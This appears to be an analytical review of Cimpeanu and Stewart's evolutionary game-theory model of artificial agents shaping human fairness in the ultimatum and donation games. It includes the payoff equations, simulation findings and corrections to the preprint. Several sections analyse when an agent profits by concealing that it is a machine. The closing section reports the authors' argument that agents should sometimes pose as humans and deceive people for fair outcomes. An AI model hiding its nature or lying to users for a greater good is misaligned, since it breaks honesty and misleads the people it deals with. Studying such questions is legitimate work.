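# Fairness and deception between people and artificial agents: Cimpeanu and Stewart's ultimatum-game model

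## The ultimatum game and how fairness evolves among people

The ultimatum game is a two-person bargaining problem that economists and evolutionary biologists use to study fairness. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, posted in December 2023, Cimpeanu and Stewart of the University of St Andrews built a mathematical model based on the game. They used it to ask whether a minority of artificial agents can make a population of people fairer, and whether the agents have to hide that they are artificial to do so. An artificial agent in the model follows a fixed, designed strategy and never copies other players. The people compare earnings and imitate those who earn more.

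Cimpeanu and Stewart assume that nobody can recognise the agents when they compute how fairness spreads through a population. They separately compute whether an agent gains by being honest about itself, holding people's behaviour fixed. They don't compute how a disclosure rule would affect the fairness that evolves. They measure any effect of the agents against a population in which people play only one another.

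### One round, and how people play it

Two people have £10 to divide. The proposer suggests a split, say £7 for herself and £3 for the other person, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way. If he rejects the offer, both get nothing and the game is over.

If both players care only about money, the outcome follows from reasoning backwards. A responder does better by accepting any positive offer, since rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who knows this offers the smallest positive amount possible. Other outcomes are stable in a weaker sense. For example, if responders would reject anything under 40%, a proposer's best reply is to offer exactly 40%. Game theorists usually discard these outcomes because a responder who wants only money has no reason to carry out the threat once a low offer has been made.

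Experiments contradicted the prediction from the start. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first one, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, with sums of a few German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37% of the money, and seven of the 21 proposers split it equally. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

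Later experiments produced somewhat higher offers. In *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) report that offers usually average 40 to 50% of the sum and that responders almost always accept them. They add that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, a 2025 article, gives a lower rejection rate for rich Western societies, where responders reject offers under 20% about half the time. People clearly refuse low offers, but how often they do so is less certain. Offers also depend on the setting. When Güth and his colleague Tietz auctioned off the two roles, so that players had paid for their position, equal splits nearly disappeared and offers settled at around a third of the sum.

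### Strategies and social learning

In evolutionary models of the game, each person's strategy consists of two numbers. The offer p is the share of the sum they give away as proposer, and the acceptance threshold q is the smallest share they will accept as responder. Cimpeanu and Stewart write the pair as {p, q}. Someone who plays {0.4, 0.3} offers £4 out of £10 and turns down anything under £3. Everybody plays everybody else, and a person's payoff is their earnings as proposer plus their earnings as responder. If two people both play {0.4, 0.3}, each earns 0.6 as proposer and 0.4 as responder, for a total of 1.

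Strategies change through social learning, the process by which people copy others who earn more, with occasional small random changes. Person i looks at another person, j, and copies j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[σ(W_i − W_j)])

where W_i and W_j are the two people's average payoffs and σ sets how strongly the difference counts. Take W_i = 0.9, W_j = 1.1 and σ = 10. The exponent is −2, and i copies j with probability 0.88, while j would copy i with probability 0.12. If the payoffs are equal, copying is a coin toss. In the paper's main simulations σ is 2,000, and a gap of one thousandth of the sum is then enough for the same 88%. (These probabilities follow from the formula; the paper does not print them.)

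Tracking a hundred people at once is complicated, so Cimpeanu and Stewart also use a simpler method called adaptive dynamics. They assume that everyone plays the same strategy {p, q} and that one person then changes one of the two numbers slightly. If that person now earns more than the others, they copy the change and it spreads, but if the person earns less, it dies out. A strategy is an equilibrium if no small change to it earns more.

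### Why offers sink to nothing

Suppose everyone plays {0.40, 0.40} and there are no artificial agents. Each person earns 1.00. One person can change strategy in four ways. The payoffs below follow from the rules of the game, with a step of 0.05 for readability; the paper makes the same comparisons in symbols.

| Change by one person | Effect | That person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the offer to 0.45 | Everyone accepts, but the proposer keeps less | 0.95 |
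| Lowers the offer to 0.35 | Everyone rejects it | 0.40 |
| Raises the threshold to 0.45 | The person rejects every offer | 0.60 |
| Lowers the threshold to 0.35 | Nothing changes | 1.00 |

A person who lowers their threshold still earns the same as everyone else, because nobody is making offers that low. Others copy that person with probability 1/2, so the lower threshold can spread by chance. If it does, the population plays {0.40, 0.35}. When a proposer then cuts the offer to 0.35, everyone still accepts, and the proposer earns 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 while the others earn about 1.00. People copy the cut, the population reaches {0.35, 0.35}, and the same two steps can follow again.

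Luck can also push thresholds back up, but only as far as the going offer, since anyone with a higher threshold rejects everybody. Offers have no comparable way to climb. And whenever somebody experiments with a stingy offer, responders with low thresholds earn something from it and the others earn nothing, which tilts the drift downwards. The end point is p = q = 0. Nobody is richer there on average: at {0.35, 0.35} each person earns 1.00, exactly as before, and the same holds at zero. (If thresholds somehow sit above offers, every proposal fails, everyone earns nothing, and small changes make no difference until drift closes the gap.)

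Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, simulated a similar process with 100 players and found that offers and thresholds settled close to zero. They stayed slightly above zero because random changes always leave a few demanding responders, and a slightly larger offer earns more against them.

### Reputation and randomness

Real people offer around 40%, which Nowak and colleagues argued this account can't explain without reputation. They use a simplified game with only two possible offers, a high one, h, and a low one, l. A "reasonable" player offers and accepts the low amount. A fair player offers the high amount and rejects the low one. A third type, which this report calls soft, offers the high amount but accepts the low one. When players have no information about their partners, soft and fair players earn the same among themselves, so a fair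 population drifts towards softness. Reasonable players then spread by exploiting the soft players.

Now suppose that proposers learn how responders behave, and that those who normally offer h lower their average offer to soft responders by a. However small a is, soft players now earn less than fair ones, and the drift stops. When only reasonable and fair players compete, the reasonable ones win if they start as more than a share 1 − h + a of the population, which is 65% when h = 0.4 and a = 0.05.

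In the full game, Nowak and colleagues let a proposer offer either p or the lowest amount the responder is known to have accepted, whichever is smaller. As more players learn of each accepted deal, the average strategy rises from near zero to near an equal split, even if the same two people never meet twice. This result depends partly on allowing only strategies in which p and q add up to at most 1. Without that limit, plentiful information gives the responder all the power, and offers rise to almost the whole sum.

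Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, tried to explain fairness without reputation. In their simulations, people often misjudge who is doing well and occasionally adopt a strategy drawn at random from the whole range. For many settings, the average offer was between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average threshold between 0.2 and 0.35, where most laboratory averages fall.

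The intuition comes from a game between two people. Suppose one person uses x as both offer and threshold, and a rival uses a slightly lower number, with both numbers under 1/2. When the fairer person proposes, the rival accepts, so the fairer person earns 1 − x and the rival earns x. When the rival proposes, the fairer person refuses and both get nothing. The fairer person therefore earns more than the rival overall, despite refusing money. A player with a higher x beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin. Against rivals spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is 2x − 3x², which peaks at x = 1/3. This is also the most common strategy that Rand and colleagues derive for very noisy copying and rare random changes. Noisy copying is essential because a rare fair player earns less than the unfair majority and would otherwise die out.

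Rand and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 140 people. Those who found it harder to tell who was successful in their daily life offered more and demanded more, as the model predicts. This is weak evidence because it is a correlation with one questionnaire item.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, dispute the simulations. A strategy drawn at random from 0 to 1 averages one half, so in a selfish population random changes push offers and thresholds up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited each change to 0.1 in either direction, the averages fell. Rand and colleagues had reported qualitatively similar results with small changes, so part of the disagreement is about how large the effect is. Their second objection, about individuals, is harder to answer. If noise were the whole explanation, a threshold of zero should be the most common and higher ones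 steadily rarer, yet in pooled experiments more people set thresholds between 0.25 and 0.5 than below 0.25. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that rejecting an offer must sometimes bring a benefit, as it does when reputations circulate. On this evidence, reputation is a better explanation than noise, though not the only possible one. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, obtained fair offers and thresholds by making decisions erratic and letting players try again after a rejection.

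### Why the model assumes strangers

Cimpeanu and Stewart leave reputation out of their model, so people know nothing about their partners. They reason that online encounters may be anonymous or fleeting, which leaves little scope for fairness built on past experience. Randomness can do little to produce fairness either, because random changes move p or q by only 0.005 at a time and people almost always copy those who earn more. With σ at 2,000, the imitation formula gives a person who meets someone earning 0.005 more a probability above 99.99% of copying them.

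This assumption makes the test clean, because any fairness that appears must come from the artificial agents. It also makes the starting point less fair than most human bargaining, and it does not fit a marketplace with public ratings. The ignorance applies only to people, since Cimpeanu and Stewart assume that the agents can infer each person's strategy.

### Fixed agents in a group game

In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019) had already put fixed agents among people who imitate one another. In their version of the game, one proposer faces a group of responders, who vote. If enough accept, the proposer keeps 1 − p and the responders share p equally. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

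They first asked 400 people, recruited online, to state an offer and a threshold under one of four conditions, with 100 in each. Group size includes the proposer.

| Group size | Acceptances needed | Mean offer | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.328 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.265 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.354 | 0.234 |

People offered more when every responder had to agree. Thresholds rose as well, although in groups of ten the difference was not statistically significant.

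Santos and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 with two possible levels, 0.6 and 0.1, for both offers and thresholds. In groups of ten that need five acceptances, nearly everyone ends up offering and demanding the low amount. When ten of the 100 are fixed "pro-social" agents, which always offer and demand the high amount, more than 80% of the population, including those ten, is pro-social in the long run. No artificial agents took part in the experiment, so this result comes only from the model.

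Santos and colleagues attribute the effect to people having more pro-social players to copy and to low offers being refused more often. In Cimpeanu and Stewart's model, by contrast, people copy only other people, so an agent can influence them only by changing what each strategy earns. They call it nudging when agents play so that people earn more by making fairer offers and demanding fairer shares. Nudging can succeed, fail, or leave people fair to the agents but selfish with one another.

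## Artificial agents that people cannot recognise

When Cimpeanu and Stewart compute how fairness spreads, they set honesty (β), the probability that a person knows a partner is artificial, to zero, so people use the same offer and the same threshold with everybody. In the main simulations, the share of artificial partners (γ) is 0.1, so one interaction in ten is with an agent. A population with 100 people needs 11 agents to reach that share.

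### How the agents play

An agent that receives an offer p accepts it with probability

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp[θ(p_c − p)])

This acceptance curve is S-shaped. The midpoint p_c is the offer that agents accept half the time, and the steepness θ sets how sharply acceptance rises around it. With p_c = 0.25 and θ = 100, agents accept an offer of 0.20 less than 1% of the time, an offer of 0.25 half the time and an offer of 0.30 more than 99% of the time. A proposer's average earnings from an agent are (1 − p)f(p), or 0.005, 0.375 and 0.695 for those three offers. An offer of 0.35 earns the proposer only 0.65, because the agent would almost certainly have accepted less.

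When an agent proposes, it estimates the other person's acceptance threshold and offers exactly that. Someone who would settle for 0.2 gets 0.2, and someone who holds out for 0.4 gets 0.4. If the estimate is too low, the person refuses. Accuracy (α) is the probability that the agent does not underestimate. Cimpeanu and Stewart ignore the small bonus that people get when an agent overestimates, so a person who plays {p, q} earns on average

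(1 − p)f(p) + αq

from an agent. That person's overall payoff is 1 − γ times their average earnings from people, plus γ times this amount.

Both rules reward fairness. The acceptance curve gives people a reason to raise an offer that agents would probably refuse. Because agents match their offers to thresholds, people also have a reason to demand more, which they did not have when they played only one another. But nine in ten partners are still people, who reward different behaviour.

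### Three outcomes

Start with a population in which everyone offers and demands the same amount, so that people accept one another's offers. One person now raises their offer by a small amount δ. With other people this simply costs δ, because they would have accepted the old offer. With agents, the person's earnings change by δ[(1 − p)f′(p) − f(p)], where f′(p) is the slope of the acceptance curve. The person has a better chance of a deal but gives away more in each one. Offers keep rising as long as the gain from agents, weighted by γ, exceeds the loss to people, weighted by 1 − γ. They stop at r*, where the two are equal:

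(1 − r*)f′(r*) = f(r*) + (1 − γ)/γ

Thresholds rise to the same level because agents offer more to people who demand more, but thresholds still don't rise above the usual offer. Cimpeanu and Stewart call this outcome, p = q = r*, successful nudging.

When γ = 0.1, the last term in the equation is 9, because a person meets nine people for every agent. The equation then has a solution only if the acceptance curve is very steep. With p_c = 0.25, θ must be above about 50. At θ = 100, r* is about 0.27. Around that point, offering one more percentage point of the sum raises the agents' chance of accepting by about 13 percentage points.

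Nudging fails if the population ends up at p = q = 0, as it does without agents. Agents refuse a slightly positive offer almost as often as they refuse an offer of zero, so a person who raises their offer gives money to other people and gets nothing back.

Cimpeanu and Stewart call the remaining outcome "unintended consequences". It begins when thresholds are above offers. People then reject one another's offers, and a small change in either number usually makes no difference to that. Only agents pay anything, so people adapt to agents alone. Thresholds rise to 0.5, the highest value in the simulations, because agents pay whatever a person demands. Offers settle at p*, the most profitable offer to make to an agent:

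(1 − p*)f′(p*) = f(p*)

At θ = 100, p* is about 0.29. People offer 0.29 and demand 0.5, so they trade with machines and refuse one another.

The table compares the outcomes for γ = 0.1, p_c = 0.25, θ = 100 and perfectly accurate agents. The numbers follow from the model's equations but do not appear in Cimpeanu and Stewart's paper.

| Outcome | Offer | Threshold | A person's average payoff | An agent's payoff per person met |
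|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful nudging | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Failed nudging | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unintended consequences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

Without agents, each person would earn 1.00, so unintended consequences reduce people's earnings by almost 90%, a far worse result than a failed nudge. The agents earn most when nudging fails, because they can then propose to keep everything, but their earnings do not affect how they play. Even successful nudging produces offers of only 27% at these settings, well below the roughly 40% that people offer in laboratories.

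### What the simulations found

Cimpeanu and Stewart checked these predictions by simulating 100 people. They limited offers and thresholds to the range from 0 to 0.5 and ran 20 simulations from each point on a 101 × 101 grid of starting combinations. Each of the three outcomes occurred from a substantial part of the grid, and the boundaries between them were complicated.

The payoffs suggest roughly how a population's starting point affects where it ends up. If people start by offering a lot and demanding little, as at {0.40, 0.10}, they cut their offers until the agents' refusals stop them at about 0.27, and thresholds rise to match the offers. From {0.20, 0.10}, offers are already too low for agents to accept, so people save money by cutting them further. From {0.10, 0.30}, people refuse one another from the start, and the population moves toward unintended consequences.

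Unintended consequences such as mutual refusal last only because people in the model change their strategies in small steps. With random changes of only 0.005, someone offering 0.29 can't reach the 0.5 that others demand in one step, and smaller increases earn nothing extra from people. Jumping straight to 0.5 would raise their payoff from 0.12 to 0.55, and others would copy them. Lowering their acceptance threshold to 0.29 instead would raise their payoff to 0.36. Real people sometimes make much larger changes, so a real society stuck in mutual refusal would probably escape sooner than the simulated one.

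The designer can also remove this outcome by making the agents more demanding. When Cimpeanu and Stewart set p_c to 0.5, their simulations ended only in successful or failed nudging, and success meant an even split. This happens because the best offer to an agent is always a little above the midpoint when the curve is steep, so people who refuse one another still raise their offers towards 0.5 to satisfy the agents. Thresholds stop at 0.5, the most people can demand, so offers reach the thresholds and people start accepting one another's offers. If people could demand more than half, thresholds would keep rising past the offers and the mutual refusal would continue.

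### Why a minority cannot guarantee fairness

Successful nudging requires a favourable starting point. To guarantee that a population leaves p = q = 0, the agents have to make a slightly higher offer profitable even there. The comparison used to find r* gives the condition:

γ > 1 / (f′(0) − f(0) + 1)

With p_c = 0.25, the smallest share that can satisfy this is about 0.58, or roughly 135 agents for every 100 people, at θ = 7. The required share rises to 0.89 at θ = 20 and exceeds 0.999 at θ = 50. These values also follow from the formula. The two goals conflict. A 10% minority needs a curve steeper than θ = 50 to hold people at a fair level, but a curve that steep is almost flat near zero, where a slope is needed to get people started.

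With a lower midpoint (p_c = 0.01) and θ = 100, agents need a share of only about 5% to move the population away from offers of zero. At a share of 10%, they would raise offers to about 0.03, which is still far from fair. In principle, the agents could then raise the midpoint gradually and bring people's offers up with it. The simulations do not test this because Cimpeanu and Stewart's agents never change their strategy.

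### Problems with the proof

The proof that there are exactly three equilibria has gaps. In a population at {0.10, 0.10}, with the settings used above and steps of 0.005, each person earns 0.9100. The payoffs below follow from the model's equations.

| Change by one person | That person's payoff |
|---|---|
| Raises the offer to 0.105 | 0.9055 |
| Lowers the offer to 0.095 | 0.1000 |
| Raises the threshold to 0.105 | 0.8205 |
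| Lowers the threshold to 0.095 | 0.9095 |

Any change from {0.10, 0.10} loses money, so that point is an equilibrium too. So is nearly every other point above zero where the offer equals the threshold. The exceptions are between about 0.23 and 0.27, where a player earns more by raising the offer. Lowering the threshold cost nothing when people played only one another, but it now costs 0.0005 because agents offer less to people who demand less.

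This loss is small, and random experiments can outweigh it. If one of the other 99 people offers 0.095, a person with the lower threshold gains about 0.0009 by accepting. The slide can then resume, which may be how simulated populations reach zero. It would also explain why r* matters more than other equilibria. A population above r* can slide down to it but no further, because agents refuse lower offers too often.

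Zero is not quite stable. If everyone offers nothing, a person who demands 0.005 loses nothing by refusing and earns a little more from agents, so others copy the demand. If offers then rise to 0.005 as well, the population settles just above zero. If thresholds rise two steps before offers do, no single-step increase makes an offer acceptable to other people, and thresholds keep rising towards 0.5, so a failed nudge can have unintended consequences.

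The paper by Cimpeanu and Stewart is still a preprint, and its Methods section has some slips. It swaps the labels of Case I and Case II, which stand for successful and failed nudging in the main text. It reverses the inequality for stability at zero, although the bound on γ that follows is correct. It also leaves out the money a person saves by lowering an offer that exceeds what others demand. Correcting this omission changes the path populations take but not the formulas for r* and p*.

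### Separate proposers and responders

In many real bargains each person keeps one role, as when an employer makes offers and an applicant answers them. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) modelled 100 human proposers and 100 human responders who learn only from others in the same role. Offers and thresholds are either high (0.5) or low (0.1). Unlike in Cimpeanu and Stewart's model, people can copy the agents as well as one another.

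Song and colleagues compared three designs of artificial agent. A strict responder accepts only high offers. An unconditional fair proposer offers 0.5 to everyone. A matching proposer offers 0.5 to responders with a high threshold and 0.1 to the rest, much as Cimpeanu and Stewart's agents do. They report that when people almost always copy higher earners, full fairness takes about 58 strict responders or about 8 matching proposers, and that no number of unconditional fair proposers produces it.

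Generosity fails because an unconditional proposer offers everyone the same amount, so responders gain nothing by setting a high threshold. Fair proposers also earn less than stingy ones, so other proposers don't copy them. Strict responders work because they make stingy offers unprofitable. Once all proposers make high offers, responders lose nothing by having a high threshold, and human responders can copy it from the agents. Matching proposers reward a high threshold directly. Unconditional proposers do help when added to strict responders. A mix of 20 strict responders and 38 fair proposers achieved the same result as 58 strict responders.

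The exact counts deserve little weight, and the reasons why one design beats another are more useful. The counts are averages over an unlimited time, with random changes so rare that each one dies out or takes over before the next. By the paper's formulas, when there are 58 strict responders and all the people are unfair, a single person who starts making fair offers has a chance of about 10^−299 of converting the other proposers, which is too small for any real population to wait for it to happen.

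Matching proposers also look less reliable across other settings. Song and colleagues varied the two offer levels, the number of agents and how closely people follow earnings. Full fairness emerged in about 50% of settings with matching proposers, compared with 88% with the simpler designs. The comparison is uneven because the 88% comes from varying strict responders and fair proposers together, while the matching proposers worked alone. Matching also depends more on a wide gap between the high and low offers, since that gap is the reward for holding out. Song and colleagues also assume that the agents know every responder's threshold perfectly.

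Mutual refusal, the core of unintended consequences, almost never lasts in this model. With only two possible offers, a proposer whom everyone refuses can raise its offer from 0.1 to 0.5 in one change and start earning. This supports the suspicion that Cimpeanu and Stewart's worst outcome depends a lot on the small steps in their model.

### How language models play

Language models in 2026 do not reliably play like these designed agents. *How does AI distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models, most of them small or old. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model, and the average minimum share that models would accept ranged from 0.2% to 46.7%. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the very generous offers to the risk of rejection. But when *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum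 Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models as proposers, including GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, only five offered more when the other player could refuse than when they could not. The closest real counterpart to f(p) is in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which put the same series of offers, from 10% to 50%, to twelve small open-weight models. One accepted everything and two refused nearly everything, so these three models' acceptance curves were flat and would give people no reason to offer more. None of the three studies tested the strongest models now available or asked a model to work out a particular person's threshold and match it. A company could instruct a model to follow Cimpeanu and Stewart's rules, but these results give no reason to expect a model to do so by default.

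## When an artificial agent gains by saying what it is

So far the artificial agents have concealed what they are, with honesty (β) set to zero. Cimpeanu and Stewart later let β vary up to 1, which means full disclosure, and ask whether an agent earns more by revealing what it is.

Disclosure may change how people play. Someone who offers p to other people and demands q from them offers p′ = p(1 + c_p) to a known machine and demands q′ = q(1 + c_q) from it. The attitude shifts, c_p and c_q, can be positive or negative. With c_p = −0.1, a person who normally offers 0.40 offers a machine 0.36.

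Disclosure may also help the agent judge people's thresholds more accurately, perhaps because it can then ask them openly what they want. The accuracy gain (ε) is the fraction of the agent's errors about thresholds that disclosure removes. An agent with an accuracy (α) of 0.80 underestimates one threshold in five. If ε = 0.1, disclosure removes a tenth of those errors and raises its accuracy to 0.82. In general, accuracy rises from α to α + ε(1 − α).

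### All or nothing

An agent's average payoff from meeting one person, once as proposer and once as responder, is

- concealed: pf(p) + α(1 − q)
- disclosed: p′f(p′) + [α + ε(1 − α)](1 − q′)

The first term in each line is what the agent earns from the person's offers, given its acceptance curve f. The second is what it keeps from its own offers. An agent that discloses with probability β earns a weighted average of the two lines. This average can't exceed the larger payoff, so the best β is 0 or 1 unless the two payoffs are equal.

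This result depends on people never becoming suspicious. Even if agents disclosed half the time, people in the model would still treat every undeclared partner as human. The same agent may also gain by being honest with one person and deceiving another.

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting the terms in α gives the condition for honesty to pay:

p′f(p′) − pf(p) + ε(1 − q′) > α[ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q·c_q]

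Both sides of the condition are linear in α, so it is enough to check the two extremes. At α = 0, the right side is zero. At α = 1, the agent has no errors left to correct, and the condition becomes p′f(p′) − pf(p) > q·c_q, which means the agent must gain more from people's offers than it loses by meeting their higher demands. If honesty benefits the agent at both extremes, it should be honest at every level of accuracy, and if at neither, it should never be honest. If honesty benefits the agent only at α = 0, it should be honest only when its accuracy is below some cut-off, and if only at α = 1, only when its accuracy is above one.

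### How much dislike honesty can survive

Cimpeanu and Stewart illustrate this with people who offer and demand 0.40, setting θ = 10, p_c = 0.25 and ε = 0.1. The table applies the condition to those settings, assuming that people demand the same from machines as from one another (c_q = 0). Its numbers are calculated from the paper's equations because the paper presents its results as a chart.

| Offer to a known machine | Change in the agent's earnings from people's offers | When honesty pays |
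|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (10% more) | +0.056 | Always |
| 0.40 (no change) | 0 | At any α below 1 |
| 0.38 (5% less) | −0.028 | When α is below 0.53 |
| 0.36 (10% less) | −0.057 | When α is below 0.05 |
| 0.34 (15% less) | −0.085 | Never |

An agent earns 0.60 for each error it avoids, and disclosure prevents at most one error in ten, so the gain from accuracy never exceeds 0.06. If people cut their offers by more than about 10.5%, no agent gains by saying what it is.

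According to the paper's abstract, agents can do as well as possible without deception "under a wide range of circumstances". This is true of the chart as a whole, but less so of agents that already read people well. They have almost no accuracy to gain by saying what they are, so even a slight dislike of machines among people makes concealment the better choice.

Accuracy favours honesty only if people become less demanding as well as less generous. Suppose they offer a known machine 0.32 but would accept 0.20 from it. The agent receives lower offers, but when it proposes, it can keep 0.80 of the sum instead of 0.60. It gets that larger share only when people accept, so it gains from honesty only if α is above about 0.28.

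Without any accuracy gain (ε = 0), the condition becomes

p′f(p′) − pf(p) > α·q·c_q

Honesty can benefit an agent even without improving its accuracy. This happens if people offer machines more and demand the same, or if they offer the same and demand less from an agent that is at least sometimes accurate. Cimpeanu and Stewart's claim that honesty is preferable only if it improves accuracy is therefore too strong. The accuracy gain compensates for slightly worse treatment. With ε = 0 and unchanged thresholds, any cut in offers makes concealment better.

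### A reversed sign

In the paper's payoff equation, a positive c_q means people demand more from machines. When Cimpeanu and Stewart differentiate that equation in their Methods section, they write 1 − c_q instead of 1 + c_q, which reverses the meaning of a positive c_q. Their printed conditions on α mix the two signs.

The slip affects one of their main results, that agents should always be honest when c_p and c_q are both positive, which they describe as unambiguously positive attitudes. The result holds if a positive c_q means a lower threshold, because people then offer machines more and accept less from them. It can fail under the payoff equation as printed. If people offer 10% more and demand 20% more, an agent gains from honesty only when α is below about 0.82. The simplest fix is to read the chart with its c_q axis reversed.

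### What disclosure would do to a population

These calculations hold p and q fixed, so they show when an agent profits from honesty but not whether honesty makes people fairer. The value of 0.40 comes from laboratory experiments with people. The model's own agents could not nudge a population to a fair level with θ = 10, because that requires a θ above about 50 when 10% of partners are artificial.

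A steeper acceptance curve also increases what an agent loses by being honest. At θ = 100, successful nudging brings offers to about 0.27. If people then offer 10% less to agents they know are machines, those offers drop to 0.24, just below the midpoint of the curve, and agents refuse nearly three-quarters of them. An honest agent loses about 0.16 per person, while an accuracy gain of 0.1 could add at most 0.07, so it never benefits from honesty. Even a 5% cut in offers is about enough to rule out a benefit.

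Cimpeanu and Stewart do not compute how offers evolve once agents disclose. Nor does the later model by Song and colleagues, who acknowledge that people may cooperate less with machines but give each person one strategy for every partner. The missing step is short, at least if c_p is fixed. Let every agent disclose (β = 1), and let one person raise their ordinary offer by a small amount δ. This costs δ with other people, and it raises the offer to machines by (1 + c_p)δ. Offers stop rising when

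(1 + c_p)[(1 − p′)f′(p′) − f(p′)] = (1 − γ)/γ

where p′ is still the offer to a machine. With c_p = 0, this is the equation for successful nudging by hidden agents. Thresholds follow offers upwards as before. The table gives the solutions for γ = 0.1, p_c = 0.25 and θ = 100.

| Offers to known machines | Lowest ordinary offer that agents push up | Ordinary offer where the rise stops |
|---|---|---|
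| 10% lower | 0.26 | 0.295 |
| Unchanged, or agents hidden | 0.23 | 0.267 |
| 10% higher | 0.21 | 0.243 |

People who are stingier with machines end up fairer to one another. The agents' refusals keep the offers they receive at roughly 0.27 in all three cases. Someone who automatically gives machines 10% less has to raise their ordinary offer to reach that level, and other people receive that higher offer.

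Discounting agents' offers makes fairness harder to reach. In a population that starts by offering 0.25, offers rise if the agents are hidden, but nothing drives them up if the agents disclose what they are and people discount their offers by 10%. The acceptance curve also has to be steeper, with θ above about 56. Still, if attitudes are fixed, disclosure doesn't necessarily undermine nudging, and it can even raise the level of fairness that nudging achieves.

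Fixed attitudes are a strong assumption, though, because people who can recognise machines may learn a separate strategy for them. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment, people reciprocated with human partners but cooperated unconditionally with an AI under the same rules for communication.

If people learn separate strategies for people and machines, offering more to machines no longer means offering more to other people, so the upward push on offers between people disappears. People would offer machines about 0.29, the most profitable amount, and demand as much as possible from them. Between people, offers and thresholds would drift down to zero, as they do without agents. This differs from the outcome that Cimpeanu and Stewart call unintended consequences, because people would still accept one another's offers.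 They would earn about 1.02 on average, slightly more than without agents, but they would be no fairer to one another.

Cimpeanu and Stewart's simulation rules let c_p and c_q change through social learning, anywhere between −1 and 1, but they report no results for a population in which agents disclose. Because c_p can be at most 1, nobody can offer a machine more than double their ordinary offer. By the model's equations, ordinary offers in such a population would therefore stop falling at about 0.14.

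### Repeated favours

Many real relationships consist of small favours over a long time, whereas an ultimatum game ends after one offer. Cimpeanu and Stewart model these relationships with the donation game, in which each of two players decides whether to give up an amount C so that the other gains B. With B = 1.5 and C = 1, each player gains 0.5 if both help. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 1.5. If neither helps, both get nothing. In a single round, each player does better by not helping, whatever the other does, so the game is a form of prisoner's dilemma. The players repeat it indefinitely.

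The agents use one-round-memory strategies, each consisting of four probabilities of helping, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a partner with a longer memory has no advantage over a player who uses such a strategy. They also found that some of these strategies fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. A player who uses one can effectively propose how to divide the gains from cooperation. Press and Dyson conclude that if the partner understands this and can hold out for better terms, the repeated dilemma "is simply an ultimatum game".

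In Cimpeanu and Stewart's version, the person stays only if their share of the total gains over a long run of play is at least q. Suppose q is 0.4, the person always helps, and the agent occasionally doesn't. With the payoffs above, the agent can fail to help in up to one round in 13 before the person's share falls below 40% and they leave.

Cimpeanu and Stewart then ask how easily an agent could come across a suitable strategy. They define findability as the chance that a random one-round-memory strategy guarantees the person a share of at least q, but no more than half. At B/C = 1.5 and q = 0.4, findability is about one in 10,000.

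The paper does not explain how the strategies were drawn, so the exact figure means little. To be sure of getting at least half, an agent must never help after a round in which neither player helped. Otherwise a person who never helps could exploit it. One of the four probabilities must therefore be exactly zero, which would practically never happen in a draw from the full continuous range. How easy a suitable strategy is to find also matters mainly for agents that learn by trial and error, because a designer who knows the formulas can calculate one directly.

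The formulas build on Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). Stewart and Plotkin found that extortionate strategies, which secure the larger share for the player who uses them, die out in all but very small populations, and that generous ones last. Artificial agents with fixed strategies don't face this pressure, since they don't have to outperform anyone to survive.

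In the donation game, disclosure usually lowers findability. If a person demands 44% instead of 40% on learning that the agent is a machine, the agent's range below an equal split shrinks from ten percentage points to six. Findability also falls if people's reaction to a machine reduces the return on cooperation, B/C. (According to one sentence in the paper, findability falls as returns rise, but the later discussion and the formulas imply the opposite.) Disclosure helps only if people settle for a smaller share or cooperation becomes more productive.

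The donation-game result supports deception less strongly than it appears to. Cimpeanu and Stewart assume that agents in this game already know each person's threshold perfectly, so honesty cannot improve their accuracy and loses the main advantage it had in the ultimatum game. The result therefore depends entirely on the assumptions about how people react.

An agent sometimes gains when people know it is artificial. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had students play 500 rounds against a computer with an extortionate strategy. Students who knew their partner was a computer cooperated in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. Cooperation did not rise in this way among students who did not know.

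### Deception for a good cause

Cimpeanu and Stewart argue that deception in their model differs from the kinds that usually cause concern about AI, because it is "always in service of generating fair outcomes". They suggest that agents should at least sometimes play a human character and not disclose what they are, to promote fairness in anonymous online encounters. They also cite earlier research suggesting that the public approves of machines lying for the greater good.

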